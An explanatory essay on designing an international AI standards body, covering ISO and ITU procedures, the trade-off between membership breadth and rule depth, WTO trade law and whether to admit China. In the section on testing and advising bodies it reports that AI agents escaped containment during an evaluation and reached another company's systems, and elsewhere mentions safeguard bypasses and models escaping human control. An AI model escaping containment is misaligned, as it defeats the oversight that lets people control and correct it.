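# Designing an international AI standards body: who belongs, and whether its rules should bind

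## What an AI standards body does and which bodies exist

An AI standards body is an organisation that writes rules, tests or procedures for artificial intelligence. Some such bodies also test AI systems or certify the companies that make them. A few have worked for years on AI in general. Since 2023 researchers, governments and companies have proposed new ones for frontier models, the AI models that rank among the most capable in existence at a given time. In 2026 company chiefs brought a proposal to the G7 summit. In September of that year 22 leaders, including the heads of government of Canada, Germany and Australia, asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold of capability. The United States and China did not sign, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity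 and accountability?*. (American official texts need a gloss: since September 2026 the US government has said "super intelligence" for AI.)

The founders of an international AI standards body have to decide what it will do, which countries may join and whether its rules will be binding. Its job comes first because it limits the other two choices. For example, a scientific panel can include experts from every region without asking any government to reveal secrets, but inspecting data centres requires the consent of states that may fear spying. More intrusive inspections make that consent harder to get.

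### Five terms

People often use terms such as "standard" and "regulation" loosely when they discuss AI rules. A standard is a documented rule, test or procedure that a recognised body has agreed. For instance, engineers from many countries might agree that a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within a certain distance on a dry road, and write down how to run the test. That document is not binding on its own. A regulation has the force of law. A government might ban the sale of new cars that fail the braking test, for example, and penalise makers that ignore the ban.

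Conformity assessment means checking whether a product meets a standard. For a car, the maker's own staff or an outside laboratory may run the brake test. Licensing is stricter than ordinary regulation because it forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the maker cannot sell a new model until a ministry has seen the test results and approved the sale. Prerelease review means that an outside party examines the car before it goes on sale. The review works as part of a licence if the reviewer can stop the sale, but the maker remains free to sell if the reviewer can only report its findings. An AI company that lets a government institute test its model before release has had a prerelease review, but it may never have needed a licence.

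The main international standards organisations use "standard" only for a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus, for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that some scholars use the word more broadly, for any rule from an expert body, including industry consortia. A testing protocol that a group of AI companies publishes is a standard only in this broader sense, though companies may follow it as closely as a formally approved one.

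### The jobs a body can take on

A body for frontier AI could build scientific agreement about what the models can do and what risks they bring. It could write standards, test models, verify that companies and countries comply, or punish those that do not. It could also share access to the technology with countries that have no AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar list of eight functions and groups them into four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

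| Model institution | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; little existing research to draw on |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards, help in applying them, possibly monitoring | UN aviation and nuclear agencies; the Financial Action Task Force | Slow procedures; states may stay out; unclear which models to cover |
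| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing or buying advanced AI and distributing it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities; poor infrastructure and training in recipient countries |
| AI Safety Project | Joint technical research on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from those companies |

Testing spans two rows. Research into how to evaluate a model belongs to the Safety Project, while an audit that ends in a certificate belongs to the Governance Organization. No row covers punishment. The pressure that Ho and colleagues discuss comes mostly from states, which might refuse to import AI from countries without certification, or share computing resources only with those that take part.

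Some of these jobs conflict. A scientific commission needs to be independent of governments for its findings to be taken seriously, and a body that rules on whether a country has complied cannot stay independent for long. Safety researchers may need a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is a reason to keep membership small, but a standard gains acceptance when many countries have helped to write it. The sharpest conflict is over sharing access, because the Collaborative exists to spread advanced AI, while a compliance monitor may have to stop dangerous versions from spreading.

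The conflicts are not absolute. Ho and colleagues think that the Commission and the Safety Project would pair well, and that the Collaborative could grow into a Safety Project. They also suggest that access to the Collaborative's models could reward countries for joining a system of rules. But they do not pair the rule-making organisation with any of the others. Because the paper relies on analogy and four idealised models, it cannot show that a combined body would fail, and it does not present its grouping as the best one. Singapore's government made a similar division when it proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September 2026. Its foreign minister pointed to one UN agency for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification.

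### Who writes the standards now

A committee called SC 42 does much of the formal work on AI standards. Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it jointly. They created it in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, according to the committee's ISO page. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating members and 25 observers.

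An ISO standard begins as a proposal. The committee's participating members vote on whether to take up the work, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. The experts form a working group and write the draft as independent specialists, not as national delegates. When they agree on a text, the full committee comments on it, and then all national member bodies vote on it over three months. To pass, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Before publication, the draft must pass a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same conditions.

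The second condition lets a minority defeat a draft. If only SC 42's 45 participating members voted and none abstained, 30 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but 12 votes against would defeat the draft. Each of those 12 countries would have to attach a technical comment, because the count leaves out negative votes without one.

This process takes years. Until October 2026, projects ran on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. On 5 October, ISO (2026) replaced these with a single limit of 36 months to reach approval. A full international standard may receive one extension of up to 12 months, and a project that misses its deadline lapses automatically. Preliminary work before the formal proposal may take up to 24 more months, so an idea that used every allowance would need about six years. Three months before the new rules took effect, one long-time member of a related committee guessed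 in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* that national bodies that dislike a draft might be tempted to raise side issues until its time ran out.

ISO also has a shorter route, the Adoption Process, which lets a committee adopt a document that an outside organisation has already written as an international standard if it fills a recognised gap. This process replaced older fast-track procedures, which Roberts and Ziosi considered still too slow for AI, and more open to corporate capture because outside documents received less rigorous scrutiny. Nobody can yet tell whether the new process does better.

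The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards. In March 2025 it adopted a recommendation for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the recommendation into a working test system. Critics complain that the ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some major US companies have dropped out. Fort (2024) therefore judged ISO and the IEC more promising than the ITU for AI standards in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

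### Who tests, advises and enforces

Governments have set up specialised institutes to test unreleased AI models, which requires the developers' cooperation. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test frontier models by agreement with the developers, so a company can decline. US executive order 14409 also relies on a voluntary process. By August 2024, Japan, Singapore and Canada had founded institutes too, and observers often counted the European Union's AI Office as a similar body.

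Fort argues that such institutes suit standards work because they employ technical experts inside government, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together a country's companies and researchers. Plans for an international network of them emerged at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Ten members launched it that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network compares and improves testing methods and has no power over companies.

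The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, works to establish scientific consensus and comes closest to the Commission that Ho and colleagues imagined. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, the panel warned that the evidence needed to guide AI policy may arrive too late for governments to act on it. That month, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. Governments discuss such findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue makes law. According to Stokel-Walker, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in Geneva that binding global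 frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

National and regional authorities therefore remain responsible for checking compliance and punishing violations. California and the European Union impose binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, while many other places impose none. The companies mostly decide who can use the models, within limits that governments set. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Countries that relied on those models had no international body to appeal to.

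### Why general standards bodies struggle with frontier models

SC 42 already has members, procedures and a reputation, so a founder might reasonably ask why it cannot do the work of a new body. Roberts and Ziosi put a version of that question to 50 people who write AI standards, work in rival organisations, or use standards in government and business. Their case study was fairness in large language models, which they do not claim represents every AI issue.

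Interviewees complained that few companies had adopted international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. Companies follow some standards because their products fail without them. A train, for example, cannot run on track of the wrong gauge. Companies lack that incentive to follow a safety standard for a language model, since the model works just as well without it and much of the harm falls on other people. Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by overlapping guidance from industry groups and government institutes.

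The people who know the newest models best are often missing from the committees. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent. Some older technology companies, however, have placed experts on several national committees at once, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Few charities or small firms can commit that much time. Efforts to widen participation also caused problems, because new arrivals reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed.

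Fairness raised another difficulty because countries disagree about what it means. Under a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain. Such disagreement is probably less of a problem for the gravest risks, since governments should find it easier to agree that a model must not help someone build a biological weapon than to agree on fair hiring. They would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which laboratory tests cannot determine.

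The problem of speed applies fully here. A brake test stays useful for years because brakes change slowly, but developers update language models so often that a certificate may lose its value soon after an assessor issues it. Experts also cannot reach consensus on a test method while the science is unsettled. Fort adds that SC 42 waits for members to propose work instead of setting its own agenda, and that committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

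Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the established standards organisations should keep to well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and write standards for matters such as risk management. Industry consortia and government institutes would handle the "leading edge" by writing detailed specifications for how to test the latest models, and the standards organisations would rely on these groups informally to fill in the technical detail of broader standards. The study found that two consortia, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which builds benchmarks, already had liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee, SC 42, while relations with the government institutes appeared weak. A copy of the SC 42 page from June 2026 lists both consortia among the committee's partner organisations, but no AI safety institute. That is only weak evidence that the institutes are distant from the committee, because an institute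 can also take part through its own country's standards body.

A founder who accepts this division has little reason to duplicate SC 42. The larger gap is in test methods that several countries accept and that experts can revise within months. The people who write these methods will need regular access to models that companies have not yet released.

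## How many members to admit: depth against breadth

Besides raising the risk of leaks, a large membership can weaken a body's rules. If a standard needs every member's consent, it can be no stricter than the most reluctant member will accept, and a single newcomer may lower it for everyone. Political scientists call this the trade-off between depth (how far an agreement changes what its members do) and breadth (how many members it has).

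### Starting with the willing

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made a theoretical case for founding an organisation with few members and enlarging it over time. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disagrees with them but illustrates their reasoning with an example in which eleven states share a body of water. Each state has a preferred limit on pollution, and the members vote on a single limit. A majority vote leads to the middle member's preference, because any stricter or laxer proposal would lose to it. If all eleven states join, the limit is the one preferred by the sixth-strictest state. If only the five strictest join, it is the one preferred by the third-strictest, which is much tighter. The five can then admit other states as those states come to prefer a tighter limit.

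A new member's effect on the limit depends heavily on the voting rule. If the group of five admitted the laxest of the eleven states, majority voting would shift the limit only to somewhere between the preferences of the third and fourth states. Under unanimity, that state could block any limit it disliked.

The comparison also leaves out the states that stay outside the group, which keep polluting without a limit. As Gilligan points out, a small group gets more cooperation from its members but none from other states, so a stricter limit does not prove that the small group is better.

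### An invented example

Some invented numbers show what this could mean for AI. Suppose that four states host 75% of the world's frontier AI development and agree on a standard with a strictness of 7 out of 10. A fifth state hosts 20% and will accept nothing stricter than 3. The remaining 5% takes place elsewhere, under no agreement. Multiplying a standard's strictness by the share of development it covers gives a rough score for each arrangement.

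| Arrangement | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four states only | 7 × 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Five states under one common rule | 3 × 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Five states, each at its own level | (7 × 0.75) + (3 × 0.20) | 5.85 |

Under a common rule, admitting the fifth state cuts the score by almost half. The state would have to accept a strictness of about 5.5 (5.25 ÷ 0.95) for its admission to raise the score. A state that hosted only 5% would have to accept about 6.6, because it would add so little coverage. Admitting a small state therefore lowers the score most when everyone must follow one rule and each member can veto it.

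If each state keeps its own level, the fifth state adds 0.6 to the score. This assumes the state would otherwise have had no rules. If its domestic law already imposed a strictness of 3, its membership would add nothing to the score, although the other members might learn more about what its developers were doing.

### When members may take on different obligations

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between depth and breadth appears only when an agreement requires the same policy from everyone. Many agreements allow policies to differ. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set a different limit on greenhouse gas emissions for each country that took on a target. A reluctant state wants freedom to pollute but gains nothing when the other members pollute more, so they have no reason to relax their own limits to attract it.

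Gilligan shows this formally with a model of the bargaining. One state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets an emissions limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, a randomly chosen state makes the next proposal. Each state dislikes cutting its own emissions below the level it would choose alone, and dislikes any emissions from the others. If state *i* emits *x<sub>i</sub>* and would prefer to emit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its payoff is −(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>i</sub>*)² minus the sum of the squares of the other states' emissions.

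In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. The fifth state's extra pollution explains only part of the difference, because the four also cut less without it. Together they emit about 1.5 units, compared with 0.8 under the wider treaty. If the fifth state joins the treaty, the four can offer deeper cuts in return for its reduction from 2 units to 1.34.

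The result depends on the model's unanimity requirement, which few real treaties have. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts and make none, but it signs because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. The founders of an AI body could create a similar condition with a clause that brings the agreement into force only when states hosting, say, 90% of frontier development have ratified it. In the invented example, the agreement could not take effect without the fifth state, which could therefore demand concessions.

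Gilligan also makes an exception for agreements whose whole purpose is a single policy, such as a common currency. AI standards fall partly under this exception, because countries that want to rely on each other's test results must run the same test in the same way, and a reluctant member could delay that work. They can set different pass marks, but if they also accept each other's approvals, a developer could get its model approved in the laxest country and sell it in all of them. Different obligations are therefore safest when each country keeps the right to refuse a model that another has passed.

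### When the laxest developer sets the risk

The scores above assume that strict rules in one country make up for lax rules in another. Some AI risks may not work like that. If one badly guarded model is enough to help someone build a biological weapon, careful developers elsewhere cannot make up for it.

Now suppose that the laxest developer alone determines the harm, and that the developers responsible for the last 5% of development are too far behind to build a dangerous model. Protection then equals the lowest strictness in any of the five states. It is 0 while the fifth state stays outside without rules, and it rises to 3 when that state joins, whether the other four keep their level of 7 or come down to 3. Admitting the fifth state therefore increases protection even under the common rule that nearly halved the score before. If the remaining 5% could also produce a dangerous model,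 protection would stay at 0 until those countries joined too.

Most real risks probably lie between the two cases. After the fifth state joins, the other four still have a reason to stay at 7, because their care leaves fewer places where something can go wrong.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues for broad membership and against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As Ryan describes it, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, and hopes for universal participation in the longer term. Ryan objects that a biological weapon would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances. Ryan also argues that a closed coalition would need, but lack, a view of the risks outside its borders and legitimacy among countries that had no part in writing the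 rules.

The objection about legitimacy is the stronger of the two. A coalition that hosts most frontier development can inspect most of it without asking anyone else, and a wide membership does not guarantee inspections. Ryan's own example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which is open to all states. Its members spent a decade negotiating a way to verify compliance, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan cites this history as a reason to start designing verification early.

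### What happened as the trade bodies grew

Few researchers have tested whether larger organisations achieve less, partly because depth is hard to measure. The tests that compared agreements at their founding found little sign of a trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) instead examined two organisations as they grew: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began work in 1948, and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Both decided by consensus. The study used trade data up to 2012 to estimate how much more two countries imported from each other when both were members, controlling for lasting features of each pair of countries and for each country's circumstances in each year.

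In the main estimates, the effect of joint membership on trade shrank as each organization grew. When the GATT had ten members, joint membership raised trade by about 20%. The effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero at around 60 members, in the mid-1960s. For the WTO, the effect began at nearly 50%, with 98 members, and was also indistinguishable from zero by about 148 members, in 2005.

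The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. When Bearce and colleagues used a second statistical method, the decline disappeared for the GATT but remained for the WTO. Membership also grew almost every year, so the data would look much the same if joint membership came to matter less for some other reason, such as tariffs that were already low.

Bearce and colleagues blame the consensus rule, which let any member hold up new commitments and, under the GATT, let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling against it. They describe one exception, the negotiations that created the WTO, which strengthened the rules with around 100 countries taking part, but only after the United States and the European Community used their economic power to force a conclusion. If this explanation is right, a founder should worry less about the number of members than about giving each one a veto.

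### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Gilligan's fifth state would rather stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club meant to change that preference. Each member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed target, and all members charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members.

Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. In one example, high-income countries form a club with a target carbon price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club did not penalize outsiders, but $44.1 billion better off if it charged them a 4% tariff.

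The trade-off remains, however, because raising the target beyond what the tariff could support made the club both smaller and less effective. At a target carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the available gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower global average carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining, and a small club's tariffs did little harm to countries outside it.

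Nordhaus also disagrees with Gilligan about letting obligations differ. Apart from an exemption for poor countries, every member of the climate club faces the same target, because individual deals invite renegotiation. Suppose three countries each get 100 from a shared gain of 300, and any two of them can change the deal. Two could take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third could then offer one of them a better deal, and any other division could be overturned in the same way. The founder of an AI body who lets each state negotiate its own terms may attract more members but find that the terms never settle.

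A club for AI might refuse to buy models from outsiders or to sell them advanced chips. Three of Nordhaus's assumptions fit these penalties poorly. In his model, small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, whereas a chip ban costs the seller money. He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but a large country could withhold something that club members need. Finally, he assumes that any region can escape the tariff by joining. A coalition that excludes adversaries whatever they do may slow their progress, but it gives them no reason to adopt its standards.

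### Three groups of AI safety institutes

Fort compares three groups that could write safety standards through the government institutes that test AI models. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of 2024, ten US-aligned countries and the European Union. The second adds China, or might include only China and the United States. The third works through SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, whose members come from every region.

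| Group | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | High | Low | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| Those plus China | Medium | High | Medium | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | Low | High | Shared vocabulary, technical compatibility |

The ratings are Fort's judgements. The Seoul group scores well on speed because a few like-minded governments can agree and revise their work quickly. They also probably have similar views about how much risk is acceptable, which any safety threshold depends on. But countries outside the group might reject rules written by mostly rich states. When Fort wrote in 2024, most of the institutes also lacked a mandate to write standards.

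Standards that build mutual trust could be more useful if China joined, although Fort expects US suspicion of China's role in standards bodies to be the main obstacle. An institute would have less control in the inclusive group because it could only advise its country's standards body or supply an expert.

The inclusive group's low score for expertise is the easiest to change. Fort suggests that the institutes could become the main AI advisers to SC 42's members. The committee's slowness would be harder to fix.

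Fort does not think a founder must choose only one group. The Seoul signatories could write a standard and submit it to SC 42, which could make it an international standard. This resembles the approach of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, except that the document reaches a wider group while the membership stays small. This route would also help with a problem in trade law.

### What a closed body gives up in trade law

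Kerry (2024) notes in *Small yards, big tents* that the WTO regards differing national standards as possible barriers to trade and encourages countries to adopt international ones. Article 2.4 of its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Article 2.5 also protects a regulation that follows the international standard and pursues an aim such as safety, because other countries must start from the presumption that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

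The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A closed body's standards therefore fall outside the agreement's general duty to base technical regulations on international standards, and regulations that follow them don't gain the rebuttable presumption that they create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for writing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries.

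The definition decided part of the dispute *US – Tuna II*. Mexico had challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. It argued that the United States should have used the meaning of "dolphin-safe" in a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this meaning was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation and the existing parties had to approve each invitation by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the judges were not persuaded.

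An AI body that admitted only the United States and its allies would fail the same test. Other governments would have no duty to use its standards. Its own members could still write those standards into law, but if another country complained, they would have to defend the rules without the presumption in their favour. If ISO had published a competing standard, they would also have to explain why they had not used it.

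Some founders may decide to accept this drawback. National security is a legitimate aim under the agreement. The agreement also covers goods, while a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services has weaker rules about standards, though it defines international bodies in much the same way. Enforcement has weakened too. According to Bearce and colleagues, US vetoes had left the Appellate Body with one judge by December 2019, when it needs three to hear a case.

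Penalties on outsiders raise a more serious legal problem than closed membership does. Nordhaus accepts that the climate club's uniform tariff would appear to conflict with existing trade treaties. He proposes amending those treaties to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. An AI club that shut non-members' products out of its markets would probably need similar amendments.

### Writing the admission rules

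Admission criteria set out what a country must do before it joins, which might include passing a law that lets outside testers examine frontier models before release and imposing a duty to report serious incidents. After the tuna ruling, criteria that any country can meet are safer than invitations. A country with no frontier developers could meet them easily, so the founders may want to limit its power to block decisions. The criteria are too weak if new members join without changing what they do, and too strict if the share of frontier development outside the body keeps rising. In Nordhaus's model, participation similarly fell when the carbon price was too high.

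Countries that are not ready to join can become observers. They attend meetings, comment on drafts and send experts, but they have no vote and take on no duties. Observer status suits a government that is still writing its AI law. It works badly for a country that hosts leading developers, because that country can help shape the standard for years without applying it. A founder could limit how long such countries may remain observers, perhaps to three years. It is also a warning sign if members start settling difficult questions in private meetings because observers are in the room.

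The accession procedure determines who decides whether an applicant meets the criteria. If every member has a veto, one of them can hold up a qualified applicant over an unrelated dispute. A founder could instead have the staff assess each application and admit the country unless two-thirds of members object within six months. The body has the most influence over a country before that country joins, so it could also withhold voting rights from a new member until the member passes a first inspection. The procedure is failing if qualified countries wait for years or similar applicants face different demands.

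Suspension takes privileges away from a member that breaks the rules, and the accused country should have no vote on it. Under the GATT, where the losing side could block a ruling, research that Bearce and colleagues cite found that only two-fifths of rulings for the complaining country led to full compliance. In nearly a third of cases, the losing country did not comply at all.

A safety body must also choose carefully which privileges to remove. If it expels a country, it can no longer inspect that country's developers, just when they may be the laxest in the world. The founders could write a rule that suspends the country's vote and its access to shared research but keeps its duty to admit inspectors. Repeated breaches without any suspension would show that members are unwilling to use the rule. If suspended countries leave, membership is worth too little to them for the threat of suspension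 to work.

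## Whether to include China

Admission criteria don't have to name any country, but the founder of a frontier AI body will write them with China in mind. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met heads of government at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. All three wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

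Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the coalition to exclude China, according to one unnamed person who spoke to CNBC. The same person said Amodei proposed that members cooperate on controlled access to frontier models, on trade in chips and other critical components, and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. According to OpenAI's briefing for reporters, Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate. The passage OpenAI released does not exclude any country. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke, but the details of his speech did not reach the press. He published a detailed plan in July.

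PYMNTS wrote that "the tech leaders" proposed leaving China out, but the evidence supports this only for Amodei. His reported words fit the coalition of democracies he proposed in an essay that month, which Ryan criticised.

According to CNBC's sources, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead on standards, though he declined to comment publicly. Other allies had reasons to hesitate, because the US order against Anthropic, issued days earlier, had increased European and Canadian fears of depending on American technology.

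On 13 May, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body that included China. Bloomberg first reported the remarks, and Fox Business relayed them in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* Lehane compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which China belongs, and suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. It was unclear whether the White House would accept Chinese participation. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards but expected talks to achieve only limited results.

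### What China could learn or block

Testing a model produces information that a rival could use. Suppose an allied laboratory tests whether a model can break into the software that runs power stations. The results would show which weaknesses the testers consider most dangerous (from the test questions), how capable the model is (from the scores), and which requests defeated its safeguards (from the transcripts). A hostile government could train its own model on the questions or use the successful requests against the tested model. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the administration's AI talks with Beijing, said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

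But some of this information is much less sensitive than the rest, and a body could share it selectively. The table shows one way to divide it.

| What members share | What a rival could gain | Whether China might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Knowledge that a developer's safeguards failed | Yes, in agreed wording |
| General methods of testing | Ideas for its own tests | Mostly |
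| Test questions and answers | Material for training a model to pass; hints about dangerous techniques | Only for less dangerous subjects |
| Scores and transcripts | A picture of other countries' models and their weak points | No |
| Model weights | The model itself | No |

Bessent appears willing to share what is in the first two rows of the table. Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the two governments would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA. If such sharing is safe, the need for secrecy does not justify keeping China out of everything the body does. But if the body's main job is to test unreleased models, most of its work would still be closed to China.

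Voting is another worry, because if the body decided by consensus, Beijing could hold up a test for biological risks to win a concession on chips. Such links are realistic. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, after Washington tightened its chip controls.

The founders could avoid the problem with a different voting rule. On SC 42, for example, China has one vote and cannot defeat a draft alone. Giving the United States a veto would also be risky, because Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

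Majority voting also has a drawback, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on national security. The founders could let a majority approve technical documents while each government decides whether to apply them, so that China could no longer block a standard but would be free to ignore it.

Chinese AI rules also serve political purposes, and critics fear that Chinese delegates will write those purposes into international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe these rules in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. Under measures from 2023, a generative model for the Chinese public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. The technical standard TC260-003 requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and exclude the source if more than 5%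 of them contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to obtain forbidden answers.

Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek refuse to discuss 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. Wong and Fedasiuk write that even after researchers download a model and strip out its basic filters, the weights still reflect the political content of the training data.

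Wong and Fedasiuk worry that other countries will adopt rules like China's along with cheap Chinese technology. American companies would then have to build censored versions, leave those markets or accept the damage to their reputation. This argument is mainly about trade and free speech, and has little to do with catastrophic accidents. They still want the United States to compete for influence in multilateral organisations rather than form a closed body, because working only with like-minded partners would leave much of the world to choose between Chinese and European rules.

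A narrow mandate would reduce the danger further. If the charter covers only loss of human control and AI's help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, a rule about political speech falls outside it. The charter would have to list those risks explicitly, because a word like "safety" can be interpreted too broadly. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025, for example, counts threats to "ideological safety" among the risks of AI.

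### What an allied body would miss

A Chinese developer can lose control of a model just as an American one can. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, strict rules only among allies leave much of the danger in place. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) judged that China's frontier AI had become globally competitive. It warned that China's models could cause harm across borders, for example by helping someone develop a dangerous pathogen or by escaping human control.

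Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead may help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers with less capable models can exploit them. But a lead does not make Chinese developers more careful, and developers trying to catch up may cut corners.

A better reply is that membership alone would not make Chinese developers careful either. Someone in China would have to test the models, and the obvious candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), may not be equipped to do it. Chinese experts launched CnAISDA in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs,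 and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions and advised its government. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship was unclear. Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed CnAISDA largely to have a part in global discussions.

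Several of the network's members run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. Some of these tests look for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image. Others check whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals, much as Western tests do. Outsiders cannot always judge the quality of these tests.

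Lehane's plan to link national institutes would therefore need a Chinese partner that does more than attend meetings. The founders could agree to admit China once a named Chinese institution tests the country's frontier models before release, using the body's methods, and lets foreign experts check a sample of the work. Any other applicant with frontier developers would face the same condition.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen the case for including China. Wong and Fedasiuk note that low-cost Chinese models of this kind are spreading rapidly. An allied body could ask its members to bar companies from hosting or selling an untested model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Intervention is most useful before the weights are released, and an allied body would have no say in that decision when it is made in China.

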